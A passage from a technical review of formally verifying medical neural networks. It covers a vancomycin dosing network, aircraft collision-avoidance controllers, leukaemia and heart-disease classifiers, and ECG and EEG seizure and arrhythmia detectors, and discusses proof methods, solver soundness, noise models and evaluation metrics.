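The simulation that produced the training data adjusted the volume to each patient's age and weight. The check has to use the same volume for every weight from 50 to 100 kg, even though larger bodies generally hold more fluid, because a volume that varied with the inputs would make the condition nonlinear.

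The model is also based on patients swallowing the drug, but hospitals give vancomycin into a vein for infections in the blood or organs. RXinsider's *Precision for Vancomycin*, a promotional text for dosing software, explains that the molecule's size makes it much less effective by mouth. A study whose abstract appears in IVTEAM's *Vancomycin concentration-time curves in ICU patients* used records from 401 intensive-care patients who had all received it intravenously.

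The table follows the 517 mg dose from the example, given at 12 mg/L, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Difference from the assumptions | Highest concentration (mg/L) |
|---|---|
| None | 17.7 |
| The dose runs into a vein over one hour | 20.7 |
| The volume is 35 litres instead of 50 | 21.0 |
| The kidneys clear the drug at a tenth of the assumed rate | 21.4 |
| The whole dose enters a vein at once | 22.3 |

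Each change pushes the concentration slightly above the 20 mg/L ceiling. In this model a dose can never add more than D/Vd, which is 10.3 mg/L here, so mistakes about absorption and elimination can do only limited harm. Mistakes about the volume have no such limit. These figures also assume that the network receives an accurate blood measurement before every dose. If the device relied on the model's own estimate of the concentration, errors could build up from one dose to the next.

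A developer could cover a whole group of patients with one run. The peak per milligram is highest with the group's smallest volume, fastest absorption and slowest elimination, so a network that passes with those three values also passes for every patient in the group. The interval between doses would still have to exceed the group's longest time to peak.

Intravenous dosing would make the condition simpler, since 1/Vd could replace K. The simpler condition allows 400 mg in the example and covers both instant injections and slower infusions, provided each infusion ends before the next dose. The condition would still be a rough guide for vancomycin, because the drug spreads from the blood into other tissues over time. An injection first enters a volume smaller than Vd, so the early peak is higher. Sirman and colleagues acknowledge that models with several compartments are more accurate, but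 argue that a single compartment keeps the dynamics that matter for safety. They also say the method suits any oral drug if the constants are changed, and it fits such drugs better than it fits vancomycin.

A patient may also leave the checked ranges during treatment. Many healthy people have fewer than 7,500 white blood cells per microlitre, so the count of a patient who recovers well could drop below the checked range, where Marabou's result doesn't limit the dose.

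### A network that gives no treatment would pass

Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well the network doses. They say they trained it to show that a network could meet the specification, not to find the best treatment. The verified properties limit only overdose, so they do not show whether the network doses well.

In Daggitt and colleagues' version, ε is 0.001. A network that output 0.0005 for every patient would satisfy all three checks because the dose is positive, is smaller than ε, and adds almost nothing to the concentration. The device would round the dose to zero, and no patient would receive any antibiotic.

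A developer could also require a minimum dose, for example at least 300 mg whenever the concentration is below 5 mg/L and the temperature is above 38 °C. That property is also linear, so Marabou could check it. Keeping the concentration above a useful level throughout treatment is harder. With the illustrative constants, the per-dose condition limits the concentration at the end of a 12-hour interval to about 8.6 mg/L. A network that obeys this condition therefore could not keep the concentration above 10 mg/L unless the developer shortened the interval or raised the ceiling.

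RXinsider refers to hospitals moving to dosing based on AUC, the area under the concentration curve, which measures total exposure to the drug. The 20 mg/L ceiling also limits exposure to at most 480 mg·h/L per day, but it sets no minimum.

### An unchecked answer inside a checked proof

Rocq verifies the induction but not Marabou's result. Vehicle writes that result into the Rocq file as an axiom, a statement that Rocq accepts without proof. The network appears in the file only as an unknown function that satisfies the axiom. If a bug in Marabou or in Vehicle's translation made the axiom false, Rocq would still accept the theorem. Sirman and colleagues acknowledge both risks. Vehicle stores a digital fingerprint of the network that Marabou checked, so it can detect if someone later substitutes a different network.

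Bugs of this sort do occur in tools that certify networks. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined an earlier program that certifies individual answers of image classifiers as robust. It uses global bounds, which limit how fast a network's outputs can change anywhere in its input space. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, Tobler and colleagues repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next. This left the network's behaviour essentially unchanged but made the program greatly underestimate how sensitive the network was to its inputs. The program counted 98.42% of 10,000 test images as both correctly classified and robust. Tobler and colleagues then found small changes that altered the answer for 8,682 of the images it had certified.

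That program works differently from Marabou, so the result is not evidence of how often Marabou errs. It shows that a program can be unsound even when the method it implements is sound. Tobler and colleagues responded by writing a new certifier and proving its code correct.

Daggitt and colleagues defend the use of axioms on practical grounds. Earlier attempts to represent trained networks inside proof assistants scaled poorly and supported only three operations, whereas PyTorch, a widely used training library, has about 3,500. They also argue that Vehicle's language is so small that a mistranslation is unlikely. This is a reasonable defence of Vehicle, but it does not address bugs in Marabou.

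A proof certificate would. Instead of answering only that no counterexample exists, the solver also supplies the numbers that show why. Suppose that for one on/off pattern of the neurons, the network's dose is D = 400 − 20c. With a ceiling of 20 mg/L, a counterexample would need

c + 0.0155·(400 − 20c) > 20, which simplifies to 0.69c + 6.2 > 20

But c is at most 20, so the left side is at most 0.69 × 20 + 6.2 = 20, and this pattern contains no counterexample. The certificate for the pattern is the multiplier 0.69. Finding such multipliers can take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition, which a short program can do. A full certificate needs multipliers for every case the solver split the problem into.

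Desmartin, Isac and colleagues have built a checker for Marabou's certificates in Imandra, another theorem prover, and proved the checker correct. The vancomycin proof does not use this checker. Sirman and colleagues plan to have Vehicle pass certificates to the proof assistant in place of axioms. Daggitt and colleagues expect the existing work on certificates to fit into Vehicle.

For vancomycin in this model, a shield like the one for insulin is simpler than verifying the network, and a device using it could guarantee this property without relying on the solver. The shield would give the smaller of the network's dose and (C_safe − c)/K. The Rocq induction covers any dosing rule that satisfies the condition, so it would cover the shielded network without Marabou's axiom. The shield would also work for patients whose temperature or blood count lies outside the checked ranges. With a verified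 network, however, no override ever changes the dose, and the approach could extend to systems where no short formula gives the safe limit.

### The same split for aircraft

Two years earlier, *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) had also divided an unlimited-time proof into a part about the system and a part about the network. Its method, VerSAILLE, starts from a control envelope, which specifies the actions a controller may take in each state. For a car following another, the envelope always permits full braking but permits other accelerations only when they leave enough distance.

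In VerSAILLE, a person first proves in the theorem prover KeYmaera X that any controller that stays within the envelope is safe forever. A solver then checks that the network always chooses an action the envelope permits. The per-dose condition in *Vancomycert* serves as its envelope. Sirman and colleagues derived that condition from the formula for the drug's concentration, while VerSAILLE takes an envelope that someone has already proved safe. KeYmaera X can also reason about differential equations that have no explicit solution, which would help with more complicated patient models.

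Teuber and colleagues applied the method to eight aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 270 ReLUs each. Each network advises the pilot after a different previous instruction. The analysis left out messages that the conflict is over. When the other aircraft flies level, two of the networks never give advice that leads to a near-collision, but the other six can. In one counterexample, a network tells the pilot to descend after an instruction to climb, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later.

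Those networks came from earlier research on collision avoidance, so the check was a real test of them. The vancomycin network's developers, by contrast, trained it with the specification in mind. Running the same check on a dosing network trained only for good treatment would show more about whether such networks tend to be safe.

VerSAILLE's guarantee also assumes that the solver is correct, and its two parts are connected by a pen-and-paper proof. Daggitt and colleagues criticise this connection because no program checks that both parts concern the same property. Vehicle improves on it by generating both parts from one file.

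VerSAILLE has an advantage in the properties it can check. Its solver accepts polynomial constraints, which could remove the single volume that *Vancomycert* assumes for all patients. If the volume were 0.7 litres per kilogram of body weight w, and the absorption and elimination rates stayed as in the example, the condition would become

0.7·w·c + 0.774·D ≤ 14·w

This property contains the product of two inputs, w and c, which Marabou's linear queries cannot express. Daggitt and colleagues say that Vehicle can already express such properties, but that the solvers able to check them do not yet support the standard format Vehicle needs to communicate with them.

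## Small classifiers for leukaemia and heart disease

Proving a property of a classifier doesn't require a model of the patient, and exact analysis takes little computation if the classifier uses only a few measurements. Two research groups have analysed such small classifiers, one for robustness to measurement error and the other for monotonicity.

### Five genes and twenty neurons

Acute lymphoblastic leukaemia (ALL) and acute myeloid leukaemia (AML) are fast-growing blood cancers that need different drugs. In *FANNet*, Naseer, Minhas and colleagues (2019) trained a network to distinguish them using gene-expression data, which measure how active each gene is in a patient's cells. The dataset has 38 patients for training and 34 for testing, with 7,129 readings per patient. A selection procedure picked five genes that were informative about the disease without duplicating one another's information.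 The network has a hidden layer of 20 ReLU neurons and two outputs, one per disease. The paper lists six input nodes but does not explain the sixth.

The trained network was right about all 38 training patients and 32 of the 34 test patients. The team then asked how much measurement error it could tolerate. They changed each reading x_i by a percentage p_i:

x_i′ = x_i·(1 + p_i/100), where p_i is a whole number from −P to P

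The percentage error can differ from gene to gene. The team used a model checker, a program that searches every state a system can reach, to look for a combination of errors that turned a correct answer into a wrong one. They started with a large maximum error, P, and lowered it until the search found no such combination. At 11% or less, no combination changed the answer for any of the 32 patients. Above that, a few patients near the boundary between the two diseases were easily misclassified, while others were still classified correctly even with errors of 50%.

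Like any proof of local robustness, this one covers only the patients checked. The network made two errors in 34 patients, so even with perfect readings, its true error rate on new patients could be anywhere from under 1% to about 20%.

### A proof on a grid

The proof covers only whole-number percentages, so it leaves out an error of 10.5%, for example. In principle, the answer could change between two whole numbers and change back.

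At ±11%, each gene has 23 possible whole-percent errors, which gives 23⁵, or about 6.4 million, combinations per patient. One run of the network takes about 140 multiplications, so an ordinary program could try every combination in seconds. Exhaustive testing could therefore have proved everything that model checking proved here. A complete verifier would also cover fractional percentages, and it would need to split at most 20 neurons.

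Listing the combinations inside a model checker is also slow. Naseer, Hasan and Shafique (2023) measured this in *Scaling Model Checking for DNN Analysis via State-Space Reduction and Input Segmentation*, using a heart-disease classifier with four noisy inputs. The original FANNet method creates a separate state for each combination of errors and each possible answer, plus a starting state.

| Largest error | Combinations | States | Average time |
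|---|---|---|---|
| ±1% | 81 | 163 | About 7 minutes |
| ±2% | 625 | 1,251 | About 4 hours |
| ±10% | 194,481 | 388,963 | About 24 hours |

The improved version, FANNet+, keeps the errors as unknowns instead of listing their values. The model then needs only three states (start, right answer and wrong answer), and the property becomes "either the answer is right or the error exceeds the limit". The same checks took about 3 to 15 seconds. For properties that cover whole ranges of patients, the solver varies some inputs while FANNet+ fixes the others at randomly chosen values. This can find violations but cannot prove that none exist.

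### Which patients and genes were fragile

Naseer and colleagues raised the noise above 11% to study the failures, collecting counterexamples and excluding each one before searching for the next. The network was more likely to misclassify AML patients than ALL patients. About 70% of the training patients had ALL, and the team concluded that this imbalance had biased the network towards ALL.

*UnbiasedNets* (Naseer, Prabakaran and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, suggests that the imbalance between ALL and AML patients in the training data explains at most part of the bias. The researchers started with the same 27 ALL and 11 AML training patients and removed ALL patients at random until the groups were equal, but the retrained networks still misclassified AML more often. They measured bias as the difference between the two diseases' ratios of wrong to right answers.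 It was 0.22 with the full training set and averaged 0.17 after the removals, with a standard deviation of 0.07 over ten repeats.

Measuring errors as percentages may explain some of the rest. Suppose a single gene reads 100 in a typical ALL patient and 200 in a typical AML patient, and the network switches at 150. Both patients are 50 units from the boundary, but a 25% error is enough to misclassify the AML patient, while misclassifying the ALL patient takes a 50% error. A check based on percentages would find a bias against AML even though the boundary is halfway between the two.

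None of the counterexamples had a positive error on the fifth gene, and positive errors were more common than negative ones on the second. This suggests that reading the second gene too high, or the fifth too low, is riskier than the opposite error. Naseer and colleagues propose that laboratories could save their most expensive measurements for the sensitive inputs. That would be premature on this evidence, because they did not collect every counterexample and a solver does not return a random sample of them. For the fifth gene, a solver could settle whether a positive error can ever contribute to a wrong answer by searching only for counterexamples with such an error.

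### Percentage noise and laboratory error

Expressing noise as a percentage has one advantage over the method used in most verification work, which scales every input to run from 0 to 1 and then adds the same noise to all of them. Naseer (2024), in *Establishing Formal Behavioral Guarantees for Trained Neural Networks*, objects that real errors affect the raw readings, whose ranges differ. If one gene's readings run from 0 to 10,000 and another's from 0 to 100, a scaled error of 0.1 means 1,000 units for the first gene and 10 for the second.

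A percentage limit, however, shrinks with the reading, while laboratory instruments usually have some background error that does not. A background error of 15 units would change a reading of 2,000 by less than 1% but a reading of 20 by 75%, far more than the 11% covered by the proof. The FANNet paper does not compare its 11% with the error of any laboratory method, so a laboratory could not tell from the paper whether its measurements are accurate enough.

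Measuring the same samples several times would give a better limit. The property could then allow each gene an error of up to a + b·|x|, where a is the background error and b the proportional error. For a given patient, each gene's error range is a fixed interval, so the solver's task is no harder.

Even with realistic limits, the worst combination of five errors may almost never happen. Naseer therefore also develops methods that estimate the probability of a wrong answer under noise, which may be more useful to a laboratory than a yes-or-no result.

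### Heart-disease risk that must not fall

Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020), in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, used four datasets, one of which records whether patients have heart disease. They required the predicted risk never to fall when resting blood pressure or cholesterol rises and everything else stays the same. Their network had three layers with 16 hidden neurons each and was 85% accurate on held-out patients.

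To look for violations, an SMT solver takes one patient and searches for a second, imaginary patient with the same or lower blood pressure and cholesterol, identical values for everything else, and a higher predicted risk. It returns the worst such case. It also searches for the reverse, higher readings with a lower risk. Kushner and colleagues' check of glucose predictors had to vary the inputs to both copies of the network at once, but this search keeps one patient fixed. On a dataset about cars' fuel consumption, fixing one of the two inputs cut the search from 48 minutes to a few seconds.

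Nearly every heart patient had a violation:

| Factor required to be monotone | Test patients with a violation | Accuracy of original network | Accuracy with correction | Accuracy with retraining and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 74.9% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Cholesterol | 88.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Both | 98.9% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The second column counts every violation, however small. Since the correction barely affected accuracy, most violations were probably too small to change a diagnosis.

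### Correcting the answer for one patient

The correction leaves the network as it is and replaces its answer at the moment of prediction. Suppose the network gives a patient with a blood pressure of 150 a risk of 40%. The solver finds that the same patient would get 55% at a pressure of 130, the highest risk at any lower pressure. The corrected answer is then 55%. In general, the corrected risk is

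f_up(x) = the largest f(x′) over all x′ with blood pressure and cholesterol no higher than in x, and all other values equal

This maximum is always monotone, because raising a patient's blood pressure only adds candidates to the set of x′, and the maximum of a larger set cannot be smaller. The solver has to lower both factors together, because Sivaraman and colleagues show that combining two separate searches can give an answer that is not monotone.

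A downward correction instead takes the lowest risk at any higher reading. If the network gave the same patient a 35% risk at a pressure of 170, and no lower risk at any other pressure above 150, the corrected risk would be 35%. With a cut-off of 50%, the patient would be diagnosed with heart disease under the upward correction but not under the downward one, although both are monotone. The team used whichever was more accurate on the training data. A clinic worried about missed cases might prefer the upward correction, which never lowers a risk and so cannot turn a detected case into a missed one.

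The upward correction also depends on the permitted range of readings. If the range includes blood pressures too low for a living patient, and the network predicts a high risk there, the correction can raise the predicted risk for real patients to the same level.

The team also tried to make the network itself more monotone. They added the worst violations for each training patient to the training data, labelled with that patient's diagnosis, and retrained the network. The average number of test patients with a blood-pressure violation fell from 49 to 7, but when both factors were considered, it fell only from about 60 to 40. Because violations remained, guaranteeing monotonicity still requires the correction.

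Each test set contained about 61 patients, so a gain of 0.01 in accuracy corresponds to less than one patient. The results are good evidence that monotonicity did not reduce accuracy much here, but they are not good evidence that it improved the network.

A device using this method would have to run the solver for every prediction, and the guarantee would depend on the solver being correct. A wait of a few seconds is acceptable for a risk score in a clinic, but the wait grows with the size of the network. Networks that are monotone by construction avoid it. The team tested two such designs on the heart data. One was about as accurate as the corrected network, and the other reached an accuracy of only 0.75.

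### When a higher reading does not mean a higher risk

Monotonicity is less safe to assume for heart disease than for insulin and glucose. Doctors prescribe drugs that lower cholesterol and blood pressure mostly to people they already consider at risk, so a treated patient may have low readings despite diseased arteries. Unless medication is among the inputs, a network that assigns a higher risk to some patients with low readings may have learned a real pattern.

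Very low blood pressure can also be a sign of disease, because a failing heart may pump too weakly to keep the pressure up. Total cholesterol includes HDL, and people with higher HDL levels usually have lower risk.

Where the monotonicity assumption is false, the correction guarantees a wrong answer. For instance, it could force the network to rate a patient with low blood pressure from failing circulation as no riskier than the same patient with normal pressure. Sivaraman and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use their method to impose monotonicity where it does not hold. The accuracy figures cannot rule out such errors, because the 61 test patients may include very few with unusually low blood pressure.

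A developer could show the solver's counterexamples to a cardiologist before removing them. The developer could also restrict the property to a range where the assumption is safer, such as blood pressures above 120.

### Whether a simpler model would do

Neither team compared its network with logistic regression or a decision tree, the standard simple models for a short list of measurements. These simpler models can be analysed without a neural-network verifier.

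Logistic regression computes a score b + w_1·x_1 + … + w_n·x_n and bases the diagnosis on its sign. It is monotone in cholesterol if the weight on cholesterol is zero or positive, which anyone can read off the model. Its tolerance to percentage noise has an exact formula, which covers fractions as well as whole numbers:

tolerance in % = 100·|score| / (|w_1·x_1| + … + |w_n·x_n|)

For a patient with x_1 = 300 and x_2 = 200, the score 2·x_1 − x_2 − 100 equals 300. The denominator is 600 + 200 = 800, so any errors below 300/800 = 37.5% leave the diagnosis unchanged.

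A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether cholesterol is above 240, and gives a diagnosis at the end of each path. To check robustness, a short program finds every path that the patient's data could follow within the permitted error and compares the diagnoses. To check monotonicity, it compares pairs of paths, and a tree with eight endings has only 28 pairs.

A network can learn interactions that plain logistic regression misses, for example that cholesterol matters more at some ages than others, but it needs data from enough patients to do so. The leukaemia network has about 160 parameters fitted to 38 patients, while logistic regression on the same five genes would have six. With so few patients, the network's perfect score on the training data is weak evidence that it found a real pattern.

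The simpler model is the better default for datasets of this size. A developer who prefers a network should first show that it is more accurate on patients from other hospitals, by a margin that matters to treatment.

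## Heartbeat and seizure detectors

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin, and an electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's through electrodes on the scalp. One second of either contains hundreds of samples, and no single sample means much, so the simple models that suit a short list of measurements work poorly on the raw signal. Neural networks can learn the relevant shapes, such as the wide spike of a heartbeat that starts in the wrong part of the heart, but they need far more neurons than the 20 in the leukaemia classifier. With that many neurons, an incomplete verifier's over-estimate is often too large for the verifier to prove anything.

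Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2024) tackled this by changing the networks instead of the verifier. In *VNN* (short for "verification-friendly neural network"), they set many weights to zero in trained detectors of epileptic seizures and arrhythmias (abnormal heart rhythms), so that existing verifiers could prove local robustness for more recordings.

### One network for each patient

The team trained a separate network for every patient. Their follow-up, *Formal Local Implication Between Two Neural Networks* (Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar, 2024), describes the networks in more detail.

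| | Seizure detectors | Arrhythmia detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Database | CHB-MIT | MIT-BIH |
| Patients, and so networks | 23 | 14 |
| Inputs | 2,048 | 320 |
| Convolutional layers | Two, with 3 and 5 filters | One, with 3 filters |
| Filter length | 100 and 200 samples | 64 samples |
| Dense layer | 40 neurons | 40 neurons |
| Average accuracy | 85.7% | 92.2% |

A convolutional layer slides a short filter along the signal and uses the same weights to compute a sum at each position, so it can recognise a shape wherever it occurs. In the seizure detectors, each convolutional layer feeds a max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest of each group of neighbouring values.

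The EEG comes from two pairs of electrodes, one pair on each side of the head. At the database's 256 samples per second, 2,048 inputs would hold four seconds of signal from each pair. The ECG database has 360 samples per second, so 320 inputs cover at most nine-tenths of a second, or about one heartbeat.

These networks are small for signal processing but large for exact verification. If the ECG filters read a single channel and move one sample at a time, each filter has 257 positions and the network has 3 × 257 + 40 = 811 ReLUs. The aircraft networks that Reluplex verified had 300. The first layer of a seizure detector would have several thousand.

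A network trained for one patient suits a device that learns from its wearer, but its accuracy is then measured on a patient whose data was used in training. Silva, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of ECG Arrhythmia Classification*, warn that many studies report artificially high accuracy because beats from one patient appear in both the training and the test data. Accuracy tends to fall when the test patients are new. The MIT-BIH recordings last about half an hour each, so training and test beats from the same recording probably share electrode positions and have very similar noise.

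The team could use only 14 of the database's 48 recordings, because each network needs examples of at least two types of heartbeat from its patient. A patient with no recorded arrhythmia can't have such a detector, and neither can a patient with epilepsy who has no recorded seizure.

### Why fewer weights help the verifier

Suppose a detector has one neuron and two inputs, and raises an alarm when h is above 0.1:

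h = ReLU(0.8·x1 − 0.5·x2)

In a recording with x1 = x2 = 1, h is 0.3 and the alarm sounds. If each input can shift by up to 0.3, the weighted sum ranges from −0.09 (at x1 = 0.7, x2 = 1.3) to 0.69 (at x1 = 1.3, x2 = 0.7), so the neuron can be on or off. An incomplete verifier that encloses the ReLU in a triangle has to allow an output of up to 0.08 where the true output is zero. In a deep network, every neuron that could be on or off adds this kind of error to the next layer.

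If the neuron is instead h = ReLU(0.3·x1), the recording still gives 0.3, but the sum now ranges only from 0.21 to 0.39. The neuron is always on, so the verifier needs no approximation, and the alarm always sounds.

When every input can shift by up to ε, a weighted sum can move by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That was 0.3 × 1.3 = 0.39 before the change and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 after it. Removing a weight therefore narrows the sum's range, making it less likely to include zero, where the ReLU's slope changes.

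The example combines two improvements. First, the new detector is less sensitive than the original, which was fragile because its alarm fails at x1 = 0.7 and x2 = 1.3. Second, the verifier's estimate for the new neuron is exact. Either improvement can increase the number of proved recordings, but only the first makes the detector safer. To separate the two effects, a developer could search for real counterexamples around the recordings that the verifier failed to prove for the original network.

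### Reshaping a trained network

Baninajjar and colleagues remove weights one layer at a time by solving a linear program. The unknowns are the weights and biases of that layer. The constraints come from a validation set, meaning recordings that the team kept apart from both training and final testing:

1. For each validation recording, the layer's inputs are known numbers, so every weighted sum is linear in the unknown weights.
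2. A neuron that was on for a recording must stay on, and one that was off must stay off. With all the switches fixed, the network's final scores are also linear in the unknowns.
3. The label that won before must still win.
4. Among all the weights that satisfy these conditions, the program looks for a sparse set, in which many weights are zero.

Counting nonzero weights isn't a linear operation, so the usual substitute is the sum of their absolute values. A linear program can minimize this sum, which tends to push many weights to exactly zero. The same sum determined the range in the example. The winning label has to outscore the others by some margin, because otherwise a network with every weight at zero would qualify, with all its scores tied.

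If the toy detector has two validation recordings, (1, 1) and (1, 0), and h must be at least 0.3 for both, the constraints are w1 + w2 ≥ 0.3 and w1 ≥ 0.3. The smallest sum of absolute weights that satisfies them is 0.3, and only w1 = 0.3 with w2 = 0 achieves it, so the program returns the replacement neuron used above.

The guarantee covers only the validation recordings. For a patient with x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, the original detector's weighted sum is −0.2, so it raises no alarm, but the replacement does. If the second input helped to distinguish a seizure from chewing, and the validation set contained no chewing, the program could drop that input and still meet the guarantee.

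The test results show some of this drawback. The follow-up paper gives the accuracy of the original networks, the reshaped ones, and networks shrunk by several ordinary methods. These methods include simple pruning, which sets every weight below a tenth of the largest to zero, and quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits.

| Version | EEG accuracy | ECG accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.7% | 92.2% |
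| Reshaped for verification | 82.5% | 92.0% |
| Simple pruning | 84.1% | 90.7% |
| 8-bit weights | 80.9% | 91.8% |
| 4-bit weights | 85.1% | 90.9% |

Reshaping barely reduced accuracy on ECG. On EEG it raised the error rate from 14.3% to 17.5%, or about a fifth more mistakes, and simple pruning raised it less. Accuracy also varied widely between patients. The standard deviation for the original EEG networks was 14.8 percentage points, so a detector one standard deviation below the average was right 71% of the time.

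### How many more recordings

The team ran two verifiers on each network before and after reshaping. One was *SafeDeep*, a tool based on linear programming that Baninajjar, Hosseini and colleagues (2023) developed. After reshaping, the number of proved recordings rose by a factor of up to 9 or 24 for EEG and up to 34 or 30 for ECG, depending on the verifier.

*VNN* presents these results as curves without the underlying counts, but the ratios limit how well the original networks could have done. Since the verifier can prove at most 100% of the recordings, where the gain on ECG recordings was 34-fold, it had proved at most 1/34, or 2.9%, of them for the original networks. A 24-fold gain on EEG means at most 4.2%. The final percentages could still be low, since a rise from 0.1% to 3.4% is also a 34-fold gain.

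The paper's largest gain, 76-fold, comes from a standard set of handwritten digits, for which it does report the percentages. The verifier's success rate rose from 0.5% to 38% of 200 images, or from 1 image to 76. The improvement is real, but the ratio is so large mostly because the starting count was a single image. If the original network had passed on two images, the same final result would have been a 38-fold gain.

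The paper reports that reshaped networks in general are faster to verify, but gives no running times for the ECG and EEG networks. It also reports their accuracy but not their sensitivity, the share of seizures or abnormal beats that they detect.

Training a network to resist disturbances can also increase the number of inputs a verifier can certify. In the follow-up paper, the team tested three digit classifiers with each pixel allowed to shift by 0.04. The verifier certified 17% of images for an ordinary network and 87% for one trained on deliberately disturbed images. The two methods could be combined, but the comparison suggests that a developer who can retrain the detector should try that before removing weights.

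### A robust answer can still be a missed seizure

Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector when one class is much more common than the other. In a patient whose heartbeats are 92% normal, a program that labels every beat normal is 92% accurate and never detects an arrhythmia. It is also perfectly robust, because noise cannot change its output. Silva and colleagues report that the American standard for testing arrhythmia detectors recommends measuring sensitivity, the false-positive rate and the share of alarms that are correct, as well as overall accuracy. They consider accuracy the least informative of these for unbalanced data.

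Suppose a seizure detector receives 100 segments recorded during seizures and recognises 80 of them, and a verifier proves 50 of those 80 robust. This guarantees that permitted noise can't make the detector miss those 50. The other 30 may or may not be robust. Verification doesn't correct the 20 missed segments. If some of those wrong answers also turned out to be robust, the detector would probably miss similar segments from the same seizure as well.

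Counting segments also differs from counting seizures, because a one-minute seizure fills fifteen four-second segments. If the alarm sounds after a single positive segment, one correct and provably robust segment guarantees that noise within the limit can't make the detector miss the seizure. A developer could therefore report the share of seizures with at least one such segment. This figure would be easier for a neurologist to interpret than the share of all segments, and probably higher.

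An alarm that sounds after a single positive segment would also produce many false alarms. A day contains 21,600 four-second segments, so a false-positive rate of 1% would mean 216 false alarms a day. Requiring several positive segments in a row would reduce that number, but the proof would then have to show robust detection on several consecutive segments.

### Uniform shifts and real electrical noise

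In the follow-up paper, each sample may shift by at most δ, which goes up to 0.002 for EEG and 0.4 for ECG. The team considered the networks' width and depth when choosing these values, so the values reflect the verifier's limits rather than how much noise an electrode picks up.

Neither paper gives the scaling of the signals, so δ can't be converted to a voltage. The main spike of a heartbeat is typically about 1 mV high, so a δ of 0.4 would be a severe disturbance if the inputs were in millivolts. It would be only 0.08 mV if the team had divided each signal by a standard deviation of 0.2 mV. EEG waves usually measure tens of microvolts. A δ of 0.002 would be 2 microvolts if a range of 1,000 microvolts had been rescaled to the interval from 0 to 1, but far too small to matter if the inputs were in microvolts.

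Even with a known scale, a uniform limit would be a poor description of the main kinds of ECG noise:

- Baseline wander is a slow drift of the whole trace, caused by breathing and movement. Over a single heartbeat it lifts or lowers all the samples by nearly the same amount, sometimes by a large fraction of the beat's height.
- Muscle noise is fast and irregular. Neighbouring samples move almost independently, as the property assumes, but they don't conspire to mislead the network.
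- A shifted electrode sees the heart from a different angle, so the beat becomes taller, flatter or differently shaped. The changes are largest at the spike and small in the flat parts between beats.

Disturbances of the same size can have very different effects on a filter's output. For example, a filter might span 64 samples, with 32 weights of +0.1 and 32 of −0.1. A drift that raises every sample by 0.3 mV does not change the output, because the weights add up to zero. Independent random errors of ±0.3 mV mostly cancel and typically change it by about 0.24. The worst case that the uniform property permits is a change of 64 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 1.92, which occurs when each error has the same sign as its weight. If the signs are random, the probability of this is 1 in 2⁶⁴, or about 1 in 2 × 10¹⁹.

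The uniform property is therefore both too strict and too loose. A network can fail it because of a jagged disturbance that no electrode would produce. A network that passes with a δ of 0.1 mV can still give a wrong answer when the patient takes a deep breath and the trace drifts by 0.3 mV.

A better property describes each kind of noise by its own unknowns. Let a_i be sample i of the recording and t_i its time, counted from the middle of the segment:

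x_i = g·a_i + s + r·t_i + n_i

Here g changes the height of the beat, s shifts the trace, r tilts it, and n_i is a small independent error in each sample. A cardiologist or engineer would set the limits from measurements, for example g between 0.8 and 1.2, s within 0.3 mV, and n_i within 0.02 mV. Since a_i and t_i are known for each recording, the formula is linear in the unknowns, and verifiers based on linear programming or MILP can use it without modification. Mains hum can be included as a sine and a cosine wave of unknown height. Most of the variation now comes from three numbers instead of 320, so a proof could cover much larger realistic disturbances.

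Some disturbances are still hard to specify this way. Moving an electrode changes the shape of the beat as well as its height, and g can't express the change in shape. If the device extracts the heartbeat a few samples too early or too late, the input values don't change linearly with the time shift, but a verifier can check each whole-sample shift separately. If an electrode falls off, the device should warn about the signal, so a property requiring the same diagnosis would specify the wrong behaviour.

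### Comparing a small network with the original

Wearable and implanted monitors have little memory and battery power, so manufacturers often prune or quantise a network after the clinical tests. They then need to know whether the smaller version still detects what the original did. The follow-up paper, accepted for the 2025 European Conference on Artificial Intelligence, extends the group's work to this problem.

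Local implication, as the researchers call it, means that for every input within δ of a recording, the compact network is right whenever the original is right. This property can hold even where both networks are fragile, because the compact network may fail on inputs where the original also fails.

To prove it, they define a network's margin as the score of the correct label minus the score of a wrong one. They then use a linear program to find the lowest value that B's margin minus A's margin can take when both networks receive the same input. If that value is zero or more, B's margin is at least as large as A's everywhere in the region. As with the two-copy check of glucose predictors, sharing the input gives a tighter result than subtracting one network's range from the other's. In one of the digit experiments, it narrowed the range by 84%.

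The test is stricter than necessary. If A's margin ranged from 2 to 4 and B's were always 0.5 lower, B would be right everywhere but still fail. The researchers note that they could check only whether B is right whenever A is, by requiring A's margin to be positive and minimising B's.

A manufacturer needs proof that the compact network is right whenever the original is. For the pruned and quantised detectors, the researchers could usually prove this less often than the converse, that the original is right whenever the compact network is. For the networks reshaped for verification, the two directions came out about equal on EEG and close on ECG. Distillation, in which a small new network learns to imitate the original, was the exception. On ECG, the distilled networks had a single layer of 20 neurons and did better than the originals in this comparison, with an accuracy of 89% to 92%. On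 EEG, the distilled networks did worse than the originals.

The number of proofs fell as δ grew, and the researchers can't tell how much of the drop came from real differences between the networks and how much from the linear program's over-estimates. They also tested only recordings that the networks classified correctly. The implication allows B to miss any seizure that A misses, so a manufacturer still has to establish A's sensitivity in patients.

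### Larger networks and what the proofs reveal

The ECG detector described above has roughly 31,000 weights if it reads a single channel. ECG research has moved towards foundation encoders, which developers train on large collections of recordings to learn general features and then reuse for many tasks. These encoders commonly have millions of weights, and many use attention layers, which the exact methods for ReLU networks can't handle because the layers aren't piecewise linear.

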